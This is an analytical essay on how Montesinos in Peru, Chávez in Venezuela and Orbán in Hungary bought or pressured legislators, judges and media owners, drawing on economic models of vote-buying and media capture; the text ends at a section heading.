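Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in the 2000 election, ten short of a majority. In April and May Montesinos recruited twelve opposition legislators to change parties, giving the government 63 seats. He paid five more to stay in their own parties and inform on them. He needed only 17 of the 69 opposition members. The recruits signed a receipt, a letter asking Fujimori to admit them to his party, and a promise on their honour. Mario González Inga promised to "directly receive instructions" from the bearer of the document, Montesinos.

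Legislators were cheap mainly because Montesinos had many to choose from and could try another if one asked too much. He could have bargained harder than he did. On one tape, he describes offering a congressman five thousand a month, then agreeing to twenty thousand after the man said he would spend five thousand in a week. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he let people keep some of the gain so they would want to continue dealing with him.

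The two votes beyond a majority also weakened each recruit's bargaining position. With exactly 61 seats, any recruit could have demanded more money by threatening to leave, but with 63 the government could lose any one of them and still win. McMillan and Zoido credit this reasoning partly to *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996), but that paper models a different danger, a rival buyer who always gets a last chance to break up the winning coalition.

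Buying more votes than a bare majority can save a leader money when a rival is also bidding. In an invented example, five legislators vote for whoever pays them more, and a rival will spend up to 60 to defeat a bill. If the leader buys three votes, the rival needs to win back only one, so the leader must pay each legislator 60, or 180 in total. If he buys four, the rival must win back two, so 30 each is enough to deter the rival, or 120 in total. If he buys all five, the rival must win back three, so 20 each is enough, or 100 in total.

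Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a mistake in Groseclose and Snyder's account of when a bare majority is cheapest. They accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and repaired the result with an extra assumption. Their general argument for buying spare votes survived. But McMillan and Zoido do not report anyone bidding against Montesinos, so he more likely bought his two spare votes to keep any single recruit from becoming pivotal.

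### How a vote can cost almost nothing

In theory, a briber can pay far less than Montesinos did. In the earlier example of five gatekeepers, a small reward won over those whose resistance would not change the outcome, but a pivotal gatekeeper wanted more than 10. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows how a briber can win over pivotal gatekeepers too, by promising a large reward that he never has to pay.

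Suppose that five committee members vote on a measure that needs three votes, and that each of them will lose 10 if it passes. The briber offers each member 11 for a yes vote that proves decisive, and 0.1 for a yes vote that does not. The numbers are an illustration, but the offer has the form that Dal Bó proposes. Each member's result depends on the other four:

| Of the other four, how many vote yes | Result of voting yes | Result of voting no |
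|---|---|---|
| None or one (the measure fails anyway) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exactly two (this vote decides) | −10 + 11 = 1 | 0 |
| Three or four (the measure passes anyway) | −10 + 0.1 = −9.9 | −10 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so each member votes yes whatever he expects from the others, and the measure passes five to none. No single vote was decisive, so the briber owes each member only 0.1. He pays 0.5 in total for a decision that costs the committee 50. If one person had held the power to decide, the briber would have had to pay more than 10. A committee can therefore be much cheaper to corrupt than an individual.

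This is worse than the kind of coordination problem Weingast described, because even if the members agreed beforehand to vote no and all expected one another to do so, each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

The result depends on several assumptions. There is only one briber, and he can see how everyone votes. The members care about the outcome and the money but not about how their own vote looks. They cannot make binding agreements with one another, and the voting rule requires less than unanimity. They also believe the briber's promises. Dal Bó defends this last assumption with the example of a briber who deals with many committees over the years and wants a reputation for paying. The result depends heavily on it, because a member who doubts that the 11 will arrive has good reason to vote no when his vote would decide the matter. The briber never pays the 11 when the scheme works,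 so he never demonstrates that he would.

When Dal Bó drops these assumptions one at a time, the price rises. If the briber can promise only a fixed sum for a yes vote, he has to compensate three members in full, which costs just over 30. A secret ballot has the same effect, because he can then reward members only according to the result. If each member loses 4 by voting yes, perhaps because constituents are watching, the briber has to cover that loss for all five, which costs about 20. Under a unanimity rule every vote is decisive, and the price exceeds 50. Political parties can also make bribery harder if they are strong enough to punish members who desert. A second briber would normally end the cheap capture, but it can survive if competing costs the second briber even a little.

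Montesinos instead paid legislators fixed monthly sums whether or not their votes proved decisive. He also asked them to switch parties publicly, which exposed them to blame. These differences may help explain why he paid each of them several times their salary rather than almost nothing.

*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) shows that votes can be fairly cheap even without a special payment for decisive ones. In one example, three members vote on a proposal that needs two votes to pass. Each would lose some amount between 0 and 1 if it passed, with all amounts equally likely, and knows only his own loss. To be certain of winning with two bribes, a buyer has to pay 1 to each bribed member, for a total of 2, because either of them might have a loss close to 1 and know that his vote will decide the outcome.

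If the buyer bribes all three members, each weighs his loss by the chance that his vote decides the outcome. Suppose the other two vote yes whenever their loss is below some level *v*. His vote is decisive if exactly one of them votes yes, which has probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose own loss is *v* therefore expects to lose 2*v*²(1 − *v*) by voting yes, which is never more than 8/27. A bribe slightly above 8/27 wins over everyone, and three such bribes cost about 8/9, less than half the cost of bribing only two members. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the buyer should generally bribe at least about 50% more people than she needs. Montesinos needed ten legislators, so their rule called for at least fourteen, and he recruited slightly fewer.

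In both models, the buyer gains when members think the decision is already lost. An earlier version of the second paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, gives the example of the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to a witness, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others.

### Why television cost more

Montesinos could choose which legislators to bribe, and he needed only three of the five judges to decide a Supreme Court case. But he had to buy every widely watched television channel, because any channel he left out could broadcast what the others had agreed to hide. Each owner therefore had hold-up power, meaning they could demand a high price because they could spoil the plan alone, however many other channels he had already bought.

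Besley and Prat (2006) model this in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*. An outlet that is the only one to report a scandal earns *a* in extra revenue. If every other outlet has agreed to keep quiet, the last one could earn all of *a* by reporting, so the government has to offer it at least that much. The same is true of every outlet, so silencing *n* outlets costs the government *n* × *τ* × *a*, where *τ* measures how difficult it is to pass money to the media. The government will pay only if staying in power is worth at least that much to it. If staying in power is worth 12, for example, and each outlet costs 2, it can silence up to six outlets. With seven it does better to bribe none, because if it bribed six, the seventh would still report the scandal.

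McMillan and Zoido also draw on a model from *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996), in which a firm's employees can renegotiate their pay at any time. The division of profits in the model is related to the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds when the parties join in random order. Suppose control of the country is worth 12 to a leader (the numbers here are invented). If he needs all three television channels, each is as necessary as he is, so all four parties get 3. If he needs only one of three legislators, each legislator gets 1 and he keeps 9. With eleven legislators to choose from, each gets about 0.09. A gatekeeper's price can therefore fall when the leader has substitutes, even if the gatekeeper's consent is worth as much as before.

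The other reason McMillan and Zoido give is that television, unlike judges and legislators, can make a government's crimes common knowledge, which helps citizens coordinate protests large enough to bring the government down. In Lima 95% of households had a television, while the independent newspapers reached a much smaller and richer public. "What do I care about El Comercio?" Montesinos asked on one tape, referring to a newspaper with a print run of 80,000. He was worried about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

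The controls on a government also depend on one another. Opposition politicians can do little if no channel reports their press conferences, and journalists are vulnerable if judges will not protect them. McMillan and Zoido express this with a function *V*(*M*, *J*), the value of control to Montesinos. *M* is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and *J* does the same for the judges. The two controls reinforce each other if

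*V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) + *V*(0, 1),

so that having both is worth more than the sum of having each alone. In the extreme case, either one alone is worth nothing. McMillan and Zoido think Peru was less extreme. They argue that *V*(1, 0) > 0, because controlling the media alone was worth something, and that *V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0), because adding the judges made it worth more. But *V*(0, 1) = 0, because judges were of no use to Montesinos if the media were free. With values of 6 for the media alone and 10 for both, the judges would be worth 4 to a man who already had the media and nothing to one who did not.

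These values are not estimates, and the claim that control of the courts alone is worth nothing, *V*(0, 1) = 0, is open to question. In 1997 a compliant judge handed Channel 2 to owners friendly to Montesinos. A leader who starts with only the courts can use them to gain control of the media, which would make the courts valuable from the start.

### How Montesinos kept people to their promises

No court would have enforced these deals, though some looked like legal documents. The contract with Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and barred any mention of candidates without his written approval. He paid $500,000 at the start of each month, and the channel gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he was to destroy once the channel had done what it promised. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week.

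Monthly payments gave both sides a reason to continue. An owner who broke a six-month contract of this size after two months would have lost the remaining $2 million. Because that incentive weakens as the last payment approaches, Montesinos also met television executives every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news, and his staff timed how many minutes each channel gave to the government and its opponents.

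Shared guilt also held the network together. Once someone had taken a bribe from Montesinos, each could ruin the other by revealing it. Montesinos had proof on tape, but he could not release the tapes without exposing himself, so they were useful only as a threat. McMillan and Zoido suggest in their draft that governments could break up such networks by offering immunity and cash to insiders who come forward.

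Montesinos claimed to avoid violence against prominent people. When a subordinate suggested threatening the television owner Baruch Ivcher with death, Montesinos called the idea madness. He also ran death squads, whose victims were mostly peasants and students, so his reluctance probably had more to do with practical consequences than moral objections. People who feared for their lives might have stopped doing business with him.

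Ivcher, a naturalised citizen born in Israel, was the majority owner of Channel 2. He had supported the government at first, but in 1997 his channel reported that intelligence agents had been tortured and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The state took away his citizenship on 13 July 1997, and the law barred foreigners from owning a television channel. A judge then gave control to minority shareholders. Ivcher later said that six months earlier he had turned down a $19 million bribe to give the government a veto over his news programmes.

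The punishment served as a warning to other owners, but it also provoked opposition. Crowds demonstrated in Lima, Peru's bishops protested, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government's interference with the press. Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it held a hearing on the case. In 2001, according to the case summary *Ivcher Bronstein v. Peru*, the court found that Peru had violated Ivcher's rights. CEJIL, a human rights organisation, notes in *Ivcher Bronstein* that the judges considered his treatment an indirect restriction of free expression. Punishing every channel this way would have caused Montesinos much more trouble, which is partly why the other owners could ask for so much.

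### Channel N and the collapse

Montesinos left one news channel alone: Channel N, a cable outlet with only tens of thousands of subscribers, owned by the family that owned *El Comercio*. He may have thought it harmless. He may also have expected the owners to refuse a bribe, since their newspaper was financially sound and they valued its reputation.

In 2000 Montesinos's bookkeeper, Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him paying the opposition congressman Alberto Kouri $15,000 to change sides. The tape reached two other congressmen, Fernando Olivera and Luis Iberico. Iberico was one of the two journalists Channel 9 had taken money to dismiss. Olivera played the tape at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September. Montesinos told the television owners, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you," and ordered them to play the story down.

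Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan, which probably made more people curious. Then the other channels began to show the tape too. McMillan and Zoido suppose that their owners could no longer ignore something so many people had seen or heard about. Paying for silence had been useful only while it kept the story hidden, and the threat that everyone involved would be ruined together was no longer a deterrent once ruin looked likely anyway. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela.

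Common knowledge alone was not enough to bring down a leader. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released secret recordings on which President Leonid Kuchma ordered officials to harass his opponents and manipulate voting. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in office. Fujimori was weaker because growth had slowed and the election a few months earlier had been so obviously unfair that it had already set off street protests. A film of a man counting out money is also harder to deny than a newspaper accusation.

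Some of the damage remained after the government fell. Alejandro Toledo, who became president afterward, said in 2004 that he could not remove corrupt judges because the law protected their independence.

### Whether the prices show what mattered most

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos paid the most for it. The payments do show that he valued it highly, because he had other uses for the money. Investigators later traced more than $200 million to his foreign bank accounts. But a price also depends on what the seller will accept. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month that could change a judge's life would have meant very little to them.

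McMillan and Zoido answer this objection by saying that the channels were deep in debt, which made their owners readier to sell. This is only a partial answer, since someone who owes millions still has little use for a few thousand. Comparing the channels is more helpful. If personal wealth explained everything, the owners of the small channels should have been expensive too, yet one of them took $50,000. Audience size seems to have mattered a great deal. But a bigger channel also has more revenue to lose and probably a wealthier owner, and there are too few channels to separate these effects.

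Hold-up power makes price a weaker guide to importance. Montesinos needed a majority in Congress as well as the silence of television, but he could buy the votes for that majority from any of 69 people. The low price of each legislator shows how easily he could replace one of them, but it is weak evidence of how much he needed Congress as a whole.

By the time of these payments, the government had also weakened the people it was bribing. A 1995 law let it appoint "provisional" judges whom it could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73% of the judiciary. Judges with secure jobs might have cost more. Taking over Channel 2 also seems to have made it cheaper to control. Ivcher reported an offer of $19 million, while the known payments to the owners who replaced him come to about $6 million, half of it for a share of the company. However, Ivcher's word is the only evidence of the offer, and the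 two deals may have covered different things.

Channel N is the hardest case to fit into a ranking of channels by price. Montesinos paid it nothing, and it did him more harm than any channel he paid. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) offers a reason why a government might leave such an outlet free. It changes Besley and Prat's model so that one outlet no longer informs everybody, because many voters do not follow political news. The government can then ignore some outlets, and it pays less for those it buys, since they would have to share the audience for a scandal with the free ones. If small outlets are also financially weak, a crowded market can be cheaper to control than one with a few strong companies. *Corruption via media capture* (Vaidya and Gupta, 2016) likewise finds that two outlets can cost less to buy than one if neither can easily expose corruption while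 the other cooperates with the government. On this view, it was reasonable for Montesinos to leave Channel N alone until it had a tape that the larger channels could not ignore.

Montesinos also needed the armed forces, but they are not on the price list. He controlled promotions, and by 2000 he had filled all 17 top military posts with his own choices, 13 of them former classmates from the military academy.

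## Venezuela, 1994–2007: judges and broadcasters under Chávez

Montesinos paid Peru's judges and television owners monthly. In Venezuela, President Hugo Chávez depended more on his popularity, the power to appoint and dismiss judges, and the state's control of broadcasting licences. He closely fits the definition of an elected aggrandizer. He won the presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote, and within about a year his supporters had replaced the constitution, the Congress and the Supreme Court. The judges of the old court had several chances to refuse him, but they gave way on the most important occasions.

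### The politicians who made room for Chávez

Chávez, then a lieutenant colonel, led a failed coup in February 1992. In March 1994, when Chávez had been in prison for just over two years, President Rafael Caldera ended the case against him before there was a conviction. Walker Simon's Reuters obituary of Caldera calls this a pardon, but a pardon forgives a conviction. Levitsky and Ziblatt think the difference mattered, because dropping the charges turned a coup leader into a viable candidate.

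Caldera had revived his career by publicly sympathizing with the grievances behind the coup, and he won the 1993 election outside the party he had founded. According to Levitsky and Ziblatt, he gained from Chávez's popularity and expected it to fade. Unlike the German conservatives of 1933, who had a plan to contain Hitler, Caldera seems to have thought he didn't need one.

His son, Juan José Caldera (2007), argues in *El sobreseimiento de Chávez* that people blame his father too easily. He cites press and television archives that show what other politicians said about the rebel officers at the time, and complains that some of those politicians now hide it. He is not a neutral witness, but if he is right, another president might well have made the same decision.

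The old parties did oppose Chávez in 1998, but badly. COPEI, the party Caldera had founded, backed Irene Sáez, a mayor and former Miss Universe, whose early lead in the polls vanished. Its old rival, Acción Democrática, nominated a veteran party boss who was never a serious contender. In the last days of the campaign, both parties abandoned their candidates and endorsed Henrique Salas Römer, a state governor, to try to unite the vote against Chávez. This was one of Levitsky and Ziblatt's distancing measures. But Chávez won more than half the vote, so by then even a fully united opposition would have lost.

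Business elites did not unite against Chávez either. *Collateral Censorship* (Kronick and Marshall, 2024) describes how the conglomerates that owned the two largest television stations, Venevisión and RCTV, had fought for years over banks and other assets. In 1998, Venevisión favoured Chávez and RCTV leaned towards Salas Römer. Kronick and Marshall think this was probably because of the rivalry.

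### The rulings of January 1999

Chávez had promised to call a constituent assembly, an elected body that would write a new constitution. The existing 1961 constitution did not provide for one. It could be changed only by amendment or general reform, and both went through Congress, where his opponents had the majority. Chávez proposed to bypass Congress by asking voters, in a consultative referendum under the electoral law, whether they wanted an assembly.

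A foundation asked the Supreme Court whether this was legal or whether the constitution had to be reformed first. The chamber that handled administrative cases answered in two rulings on 19 January 1999, two weeks before Chávez's inauguration. It reasoned that popular sovereignty would be mere rhetoric if the people could change the constitution only by its own procedures, but that the constitution would no longer be supreme if they could change it however they liked.

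In *La configuración judicial del proceso constituyente en Venezuela de 1999* (2007), the constitutional lawyer Allan Brewer-Carías argues that the judges never expressly resolved this dilemma. They wrote at length about the people's power to make constitutions, and readers concluded that a referendum was enough. He says that Chávez publicly threatened and pressured the court while it was considering the case, and he calls the decision the first page of the judiciary's death sentence. Brewer-Carías had argued for the losing side, but he was not alone in his view. The legal scholar Alessandro Pace titled his commentary on the ruling *Muerte de una Constitución* ("Death of a Constitution").

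Over the following months the court tried to set the limits it had left out in January. In March it allowed the referendum but held that the assembly could only reform the constitution, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Attacks on Justice 2000* (2001). In July it ruled that existing law, including the 1961 constitution, governed the assembly's election (Corte Suprema de Justicia, press release, 1999).

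The chief justice, Cecilia Sosa, was less firm than these rulings suggest. In February she withdrew from hearing Acción Democrática's challenge to the referendum because she had already given an opinion on the issue. In April, when her colleagues re-elected her, she promised the assembly "support and collaboration" if most Venezuelans wanted it, according to another press release from the Corte Suprema de Justicia.

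Chávez had won two more victories by the summer. In the April referendum, 85% of voters approved the assembly, but turnout was only 39%, so about a third of the electorate had voted for it. In July, his coalition won 121 of the 128 seats filled by general election.

### August 1999: the court accepts the assembly's power over judges

The assembly met in August and immediately declared that it had "original and full powers", which meant that neither the constitution nor any other institution could bind it. It then prepared to declare a judicial emergency. The full Supreme Court voted 8 to 6 to support this, and the International Commission of Jurists said it did so under pressure. Sosa resigned on 23 August, the day of the vote.

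Two days later the assembly set up a commission that could suspend judges facing corruption proceedings and order the dismissal of others for long delays or for having too many rulings overturned. It also told the commission to evaluate the Supreme Court. Dismissed judges could appeal only to the assembly. By the end of the year about 230 judges had been dismissed or suspended. Two appeal judges lost their posts over a decision that the assembly's president disliked. The commission chose temporary replacements without the public competition that the law required.

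In October the court dismissed a petition against the emergency decree. In December voters approved the new constitution, which replaced the court with a Supreme Tribunal. The assembly chose the new justices over the holidays without following the constitution's procedure for appointing them.

### Yielding to save the court

"The court simply committed suicide to avoid being assassinated," Sosa said when she resigned, according to a Freedom House report on Refworld, a United Nations document archive. "But the result is the same – it is dead." This was her explanation of why her colleagues had outvoted her. Some of them may instead have been afraid for themselves, or may have agreed that the courts needed an overhaul. But her explanation is plausible, and a serious argument supports it.

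Judges control no police or money, so they depend on others to obey their rulings. If they rule against a popular president and he ignores them, everyone learns that he can. He may also abolish the court or fill it with his supporters. Judges who give way on one large question may preserve their court, so that it can protect people in many smaller cases and resist the president later, when he is weaker.

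Whether this makes sense depends on two things: how much yielding improves the court's chance of survival, and how much the surviving court can still do. Let *r* be the chance that the court survives if it resists and *y* the chance if it yields. Let *V* be the value of a court that has kept its authority and *v* the value of one that has given some of it up. Judges who care only about preserving a useful court should yield when

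*y* × *v* > *r* × *V*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that yielding raises a court's chance of survival from 20% to 60% but halves the value of the surviving court from 10 to 5. Yielding is then worth 3 (60% of 5) and resisting is worth 2 (20% of 10). If a larger concession leaves a court worth only 3, yielding is worth 1.8 and the judges should resist. Judges who reason this way may concede too much, because survival is easier to notice than a gradual loss of authority.

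The concession in August 1999 was very large, because it gave a political body control over the careers of all lower judges. It also gained the eight judges very little time, since their court lasted only four more months. They could not have known that, but they had good reason to doubt that their court was safe, because the decree they were supporting already made it subject to evaluation.

### Whether the judges could have stopped him

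Chávez gained power over the other institutions through what Riedl and colleagues call a plebiscitary override, in which a leader bypasses the legislature by appealing directly to voters. Courts matter more under this strategy than when a leader already controls parliament, because they decide whether the appeal to voters is legal.

A clear ruling in January that the constitution had to be reformed first would have given Congress a veto. Chávez would have had to bargain with the old parties or defy the court before he had taken office. He might well have defied it, since he had just won a large majority and the judges had few supporters. Lawyers from across the political spectrum later told Human Rights Watch that justice before Chávez had often been for sale. Anyone who defended the court therefore risked losing credibility in the way Bermeo describes.

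Even Brewer-Carías thought some constitutional change was unavoidable. He wrote that either force or the constitutional judges would settle the conflict, and he blamed the leaders of Congress for declining to lead the reform. A court that said no would therefore have needed allies in Congress willing to offer voters a lawful alternative, and it could not count on them.

The judges had a weaker position in August, but the vote was much closer than Chávez's popularity would suggest. If one of the eight had changed sides, the court would have split evenly, and if two had, it would have opposed the decree. The assembly could still have gone ahead, but it did back down partway in its dispute with Congress. It had declared a "legislative emergency" that would practically have dissolved Congress, and after a constitutional crisis, the Catholic Church brokered an agreement on 6 September that let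 Congress resume work with limited powers. The decree on judges stayed in force. The assembly could evidently be made to compromise, and if the court had refused to endorse that decree, the judges might have won some protection in the same negotiations, though it is hard to believe they could have stopped the new constitution.

### Twenty seats become thirty-two

Chávez's supporters chose the first justices of the new 20-member Supreme Tribunal, but not all of them stayed loyal. In 2002 a majority refused to put on trial the officers accused of leading a brief coup against him that April. A leader who appoints judges with secure terms cannot be sure how they will later vote.

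In May 2004 the National Assembly passed a law that enlarged the tribunal to 32 justices. According to Human Rights Watch, the law also allowed a nominee who failed three times to get two-thirds of the votes to be confirmed by a simple majority on the fourth. Supporters said the extra justices would reduce the workload. The law added two seats to each of the tribunal's six chambers, but four sitting justices and a former one told Human Rights Watch that only two or three chambers had trouble keeping up.

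On 13 December 2004 the assembly appointed 17 justices, a majority of the enlarged tribunal. Twelve filled the new seats, four replaced justices who had retired, and one replaced a justice the assembly had removed, according to a US embassy cable published by WikiLeaks (*Cable 04CARACAS3846*, 2004). The government no longer needed to persuade or frighten the 15 justices who remained. They could still write dissents but could no longer block anything, so their failure to stop the government after 2004 was not abdication.

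In the lower courts, provisional judges served a similar purpose, as they had in Peru. They had not competed for their posts, and their superiors could dismiss them summarily. When Human Rights Watch raised this in 2004, the tribunal's president, the attorney general and a pro-Chávez legislator replied that those in charge would use their power with restraint. But even if no one was dismissed, provisional judges would still know which rulings could put their jobs at risk.

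### The tribunal's record, 2005–2013

Antonio Canova and three other Venezuelan lawyers counted 45,474 decisions that the tribunal's constitutional, administrative and electoral chambers issued between 2005 and 2013. According to Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014), they found that the tribunal had never ruled against the government. The lawyers' own figures are less absolute. They appear in Un Estado de Derecho's *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015), which their association submitted to the United Nations Human Rights Committee.

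| Type of case | Rulings | At least partly against the public body |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges to administrative decisions | 1,197 | 118 (10%) |
| Claims for money | 363 | 89 (25%) |
| Requests for urgent orders against public bodies | 966 | 17 (2%) |
| Disputes over elections to public office | 50 | 12 (24%) |

People won some cases, but nearly all were minor. The administrative chamber never ruled against the government on expropriation, price controls or oil, and no damages award exceeded $200,000. The constitutional chamber never upheld a complaint that the president had violated someone's constitutional rights. It did uphold two challenges to presidential decrees, on ports and on the attorney general's office, although Un Estado de Derecho also states that none of his controversial decree-laws was struck down. In the election disputes, nine of the twelve successful claims were between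 the government's side and the opposition, and the government's side won eight.

These numbers need some caution because the lawyers were open critics of the government and offer no comparable count from before 2004. Governments also win most administrative cases in many countries, partly because many claims are weak. The figures on urgent orders are harder to discount. Private parties got 17 of the 966 orders they requested against public bodies, while public bodies got 99 of the 100 they requested against private parties. The two groups may have asked for different things, but it is hard to think of a difference that would explain such a wide gap.

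### Venevisión accommodates, RCTV refuses

The two big television stations took opposite sides in 1998, but from 2001 to 2004 both fiercely opposed Chávez. They welcomed the 2002 coup and supported a general strike meant to force him out. Government agents raided the home and offices of Venevisión's owner, Gustavo Cisneros.

On 18 June 2004, two months before a referendum on removing Chávez from office, former US president Jimmy Carter hosted a meeting between Chávez and Cisneros at a military base. The Carter Center (2004) announced that both men had committed to honouring constitutional processes and supported further talks between the government and the media. Cisneros later insisted that they had made "no agreement of any type", according to World Screen's *Cisneros Provides Details on 2004 Meeting with Chávez*.

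Venevisión then softened its coverage, and by 2005 it had cancelled some of its most hostile programmes. Televen, a smaller station, moderated its tone around the same time. In an interview that Kronick and Marshall quote, Cisneros told The New York Times that he had feared for his station's survival. "If you go off the air, democracy loses," he said, which is the same argument the judges made. He may also have been responding to Chávez's popular support, since Chávez won the August 2004 referendum with 59% of the vote.

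RCTV did not change its coverage. In December 2006 Chávez announced that the government would not renew the channel's licence, which expired on 27 May 2007, because it had supported the coup. A column reposted on the blog PMBComments (2007) noted that Venevisión had also supported the coup, yet the government renewed its licence for five years. In *Static in Venezuela*, the Committee to Protect Journalists called the decision-making arbitrary and opaque. RCTV appealed to the enlarged Supreme Tribunal and lost.

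This could work as an exchange of favours without an explicit bargain between Cisneros and Chávez. Venevisión also gained from its rival RCTV's refusal to cooperate, because the combined audience share of Venevisión and Televen rose by 12 percentage points in the months after RCTV went off the air.

Kronick and Marshall argue that the order of events mattered. While both major stations attacked Chávez, closing one would have angered its viewers and sent many of them to the other, which was also critical of him. Once Venevisión had moderated, many of those viewers would switch to friendlier news instead. Cisneros may have saved his own station, but he also made it less politically risky for Chávez to punish the one that held out.

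### How viewers and voters responded

More than 60% of households had a television but no cable, and they lost RCTV overnight. The government channel TVes took over its frequency. Globovisión, a news channel, was the only opposition station still broadcasting, and its signal reached just two metropolitan areas, Caracas and Valencia. *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability* (Knight and Tribin, 2019) uses this as a natural experiment, comparing how support for Chávez changed in places that could still receive Globovisión and places that could not.

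Some viewers changed channels after RCTV closed. In the two metropolitan areas, the average household without cable had been watching 153 minutes of RCTV news a week. Its viewing of Globovisión then rose by 78 minutes, which made up for about half the loss. In the two cities Knight and Tribin studied that had no Globovisión signal, households lost 102 minutes of opposition news a week and had no broadcast substitute.

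Between the elections before the closure and those after it, Chávez's vote share fell by about 7 percentage points in municipalities with the signal and 5 in those without it. The number of votes cast rose by about 8% in municipalities with the signal and 4% in those without it. His approval ratings in annual surveys followed a similar pattern. The differences had mostly faded by 2011 or 2012, perhaps because people without Globovisión learned to discount what they were watching.

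Knight and Tribin also estimated that if Chávez had closed both stations, his vote share in the Globovisión areas would have risen by 11 points relative to the rest of the country, instead of falling by about 2. They assumed that every minute of opposition news has the same effect on votes, so the 11-point figure is only a rough guide. The 2-point gap is also somewhat uncertain, because only 16 of the 335 municipalities counted as having the signal, all in or near the two big cities, where opinion may have been shifting for other reasons. But they found the same pattern when they compared these municipalities only with nearby states, which makes that explanation less likely.

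Their method compares places with each other, so it cannot show whether the closure helped Chávez overall. Kronick and Marshall instead compared neighbourhoods where most households lost RCTV with neighbourhoods where many had cable, on which the station soon reappeared. The first group turned against Chávez by about 2 percentage points more. Kronick and Marshall conclude that voters punished him for taking away their favourite soap operas and game shows, and that this outweighed the effect of friendlier news. The two results are compatible, because voters punished him less where they could not get Globovisión.

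In December 2007 Chávez lost a referendum that would have abolished presidential term limits, the only national vote he ever lost. RCTV's closure also affected the stations that survived. Kronick and Marshall used language models to classify about 4,000 hours of newscasts from 2006 to 2009. Compared with Globovisión, Venevisión and Televen became more favourable to the government and covered crime less after RCTV closed. Because newspapers showed no similar change, Kronick and Marshall attribute the shift to weaker competition and not to a general fear of reprisals. That inference is weaker than it looks, because broadcasters need licences and newspapers do not. A few days after the closure, Chávez had warned at a rally that a licence could end before its expiry date.

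Chávez won a second referendum on term limits in February 2009, with 54% of the vote. RCTV lost its place on cable in 2010. Globovisión kept criticizing the government until 2013, when a pro-government investor bought the channel.

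## Hungary, 2010–2026: advertising money, media owners and a defector

Viktor Orbán, who governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, influenced the media mostly through advertising budgets and public contracts, whereas Montesinos paid Peru's television owners in cash and Chávez let a hostile station's licence run out. State companies advertised with outlets whose owners were friendly to Orbán's party, Fidesz, and those owners gave it favourable coverage and bought more outlets. The arrangement continued after a quarrel with the man who owned most of the friendly press, but Orbán still lost in April 2026 to a former Fidesz insider who owned no newspaper.

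Orbán closely fits the definition of an elected aggrandizer. In 2010 Fidesz and a small allied party won 68% of the seats in parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. They passed a new constitution, lowered the retirement age for judges and rewrote the election rules, a route Riedl and colleagues call legislative capture. Orbán could count on his own deputies, so unlike Montesinos he did not need to bribe legislators, and the people worth paying were outside parliament.

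### Advertising as a payment

A state company might advertise in a conservative newspaper simply because its customers read it. In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, the economists Szeidl and Szucs (2017) therefore counted advertising as a favour only if market motives could not explain it, using private companies as the benchmark. Their monthly data covered advertising from 1994 to 2016 by the 500 largest private advertisers, the 200 largest state-owned firms and 470 government agencies. The state-owned firms, which included the national lottery and the utilities, accounted for about a quarter of these advertisers' spending in daily newspapers.

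Until 2015 almost all the private media connected to the right belonged to the business group of Lajos Simicska, Orbán's college roommate, who had run the tax authority for part of Orbán's first government (1998–2002). His main newspaper was *Magyar Nemzet*. Szeidl and Szucs compared it with *Népszabadság*, the main left-wing daily, by calculating *R*/(*L* + *R*), where *R* is an advertiser's spending in the right-wing paper and *L* its spending in the left-wing one. Among state-owned firms, this share rose from 21% to 71% during Orbán's first government. It dropped after he lost the 2002 election, then climbed from 43% to 91% after he won in 2010. Private firms' share followed the two papers' circulation throughout. The size of the favour is the difference between the two groups' changes:

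(state share under the right − state share under the left) − (private share under the right − private share under the left).

Szeidl and Szucs put it at 37 percentage points in their main estimate.

A change of ownership in 2011 makes it unlikely that state companies simply wanted to reach different people when the right was in power. That year, a business partner of Simicska bought *Metropol*, a free tabloid handed out in subway stations. Within a month, too soon for its readership to have changed much, its share of state-owned firms' newspaper advertising rose from under 20% to over 50%, while its share of private firms' advertising hardly changed.

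Billboard advertising helped to rule out the explanation that right-wing governments were simply supporting newspapers that shared their values, because billboards have no editorial line. Simicska's group had bought several billboard companies in 2009. State-owned firms placed less than 30% of their billboard advertising with these companies before the 2010 election and as much as 93% afterwards, while the share among private firms again barely changed. Simicska's group wasn't offering the state low prices either, since the average annual profit of *Magyar Nemzet*'s publisher roughly tripled between 2002–2009 and 2010–2014.

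*Propaganda machine* (Máriás 2018) describes how threats, blackmail and corruption also steered private companies' advertising away from some outlets. If private advertisers were under the same pressure as state companies, using them as a benchmark understates the state companies' favouritism. But private advertising barely responded to changes of government or owner in the markets that Szeidl and Szucs studied, so the error is probably small.

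### Coverage in return

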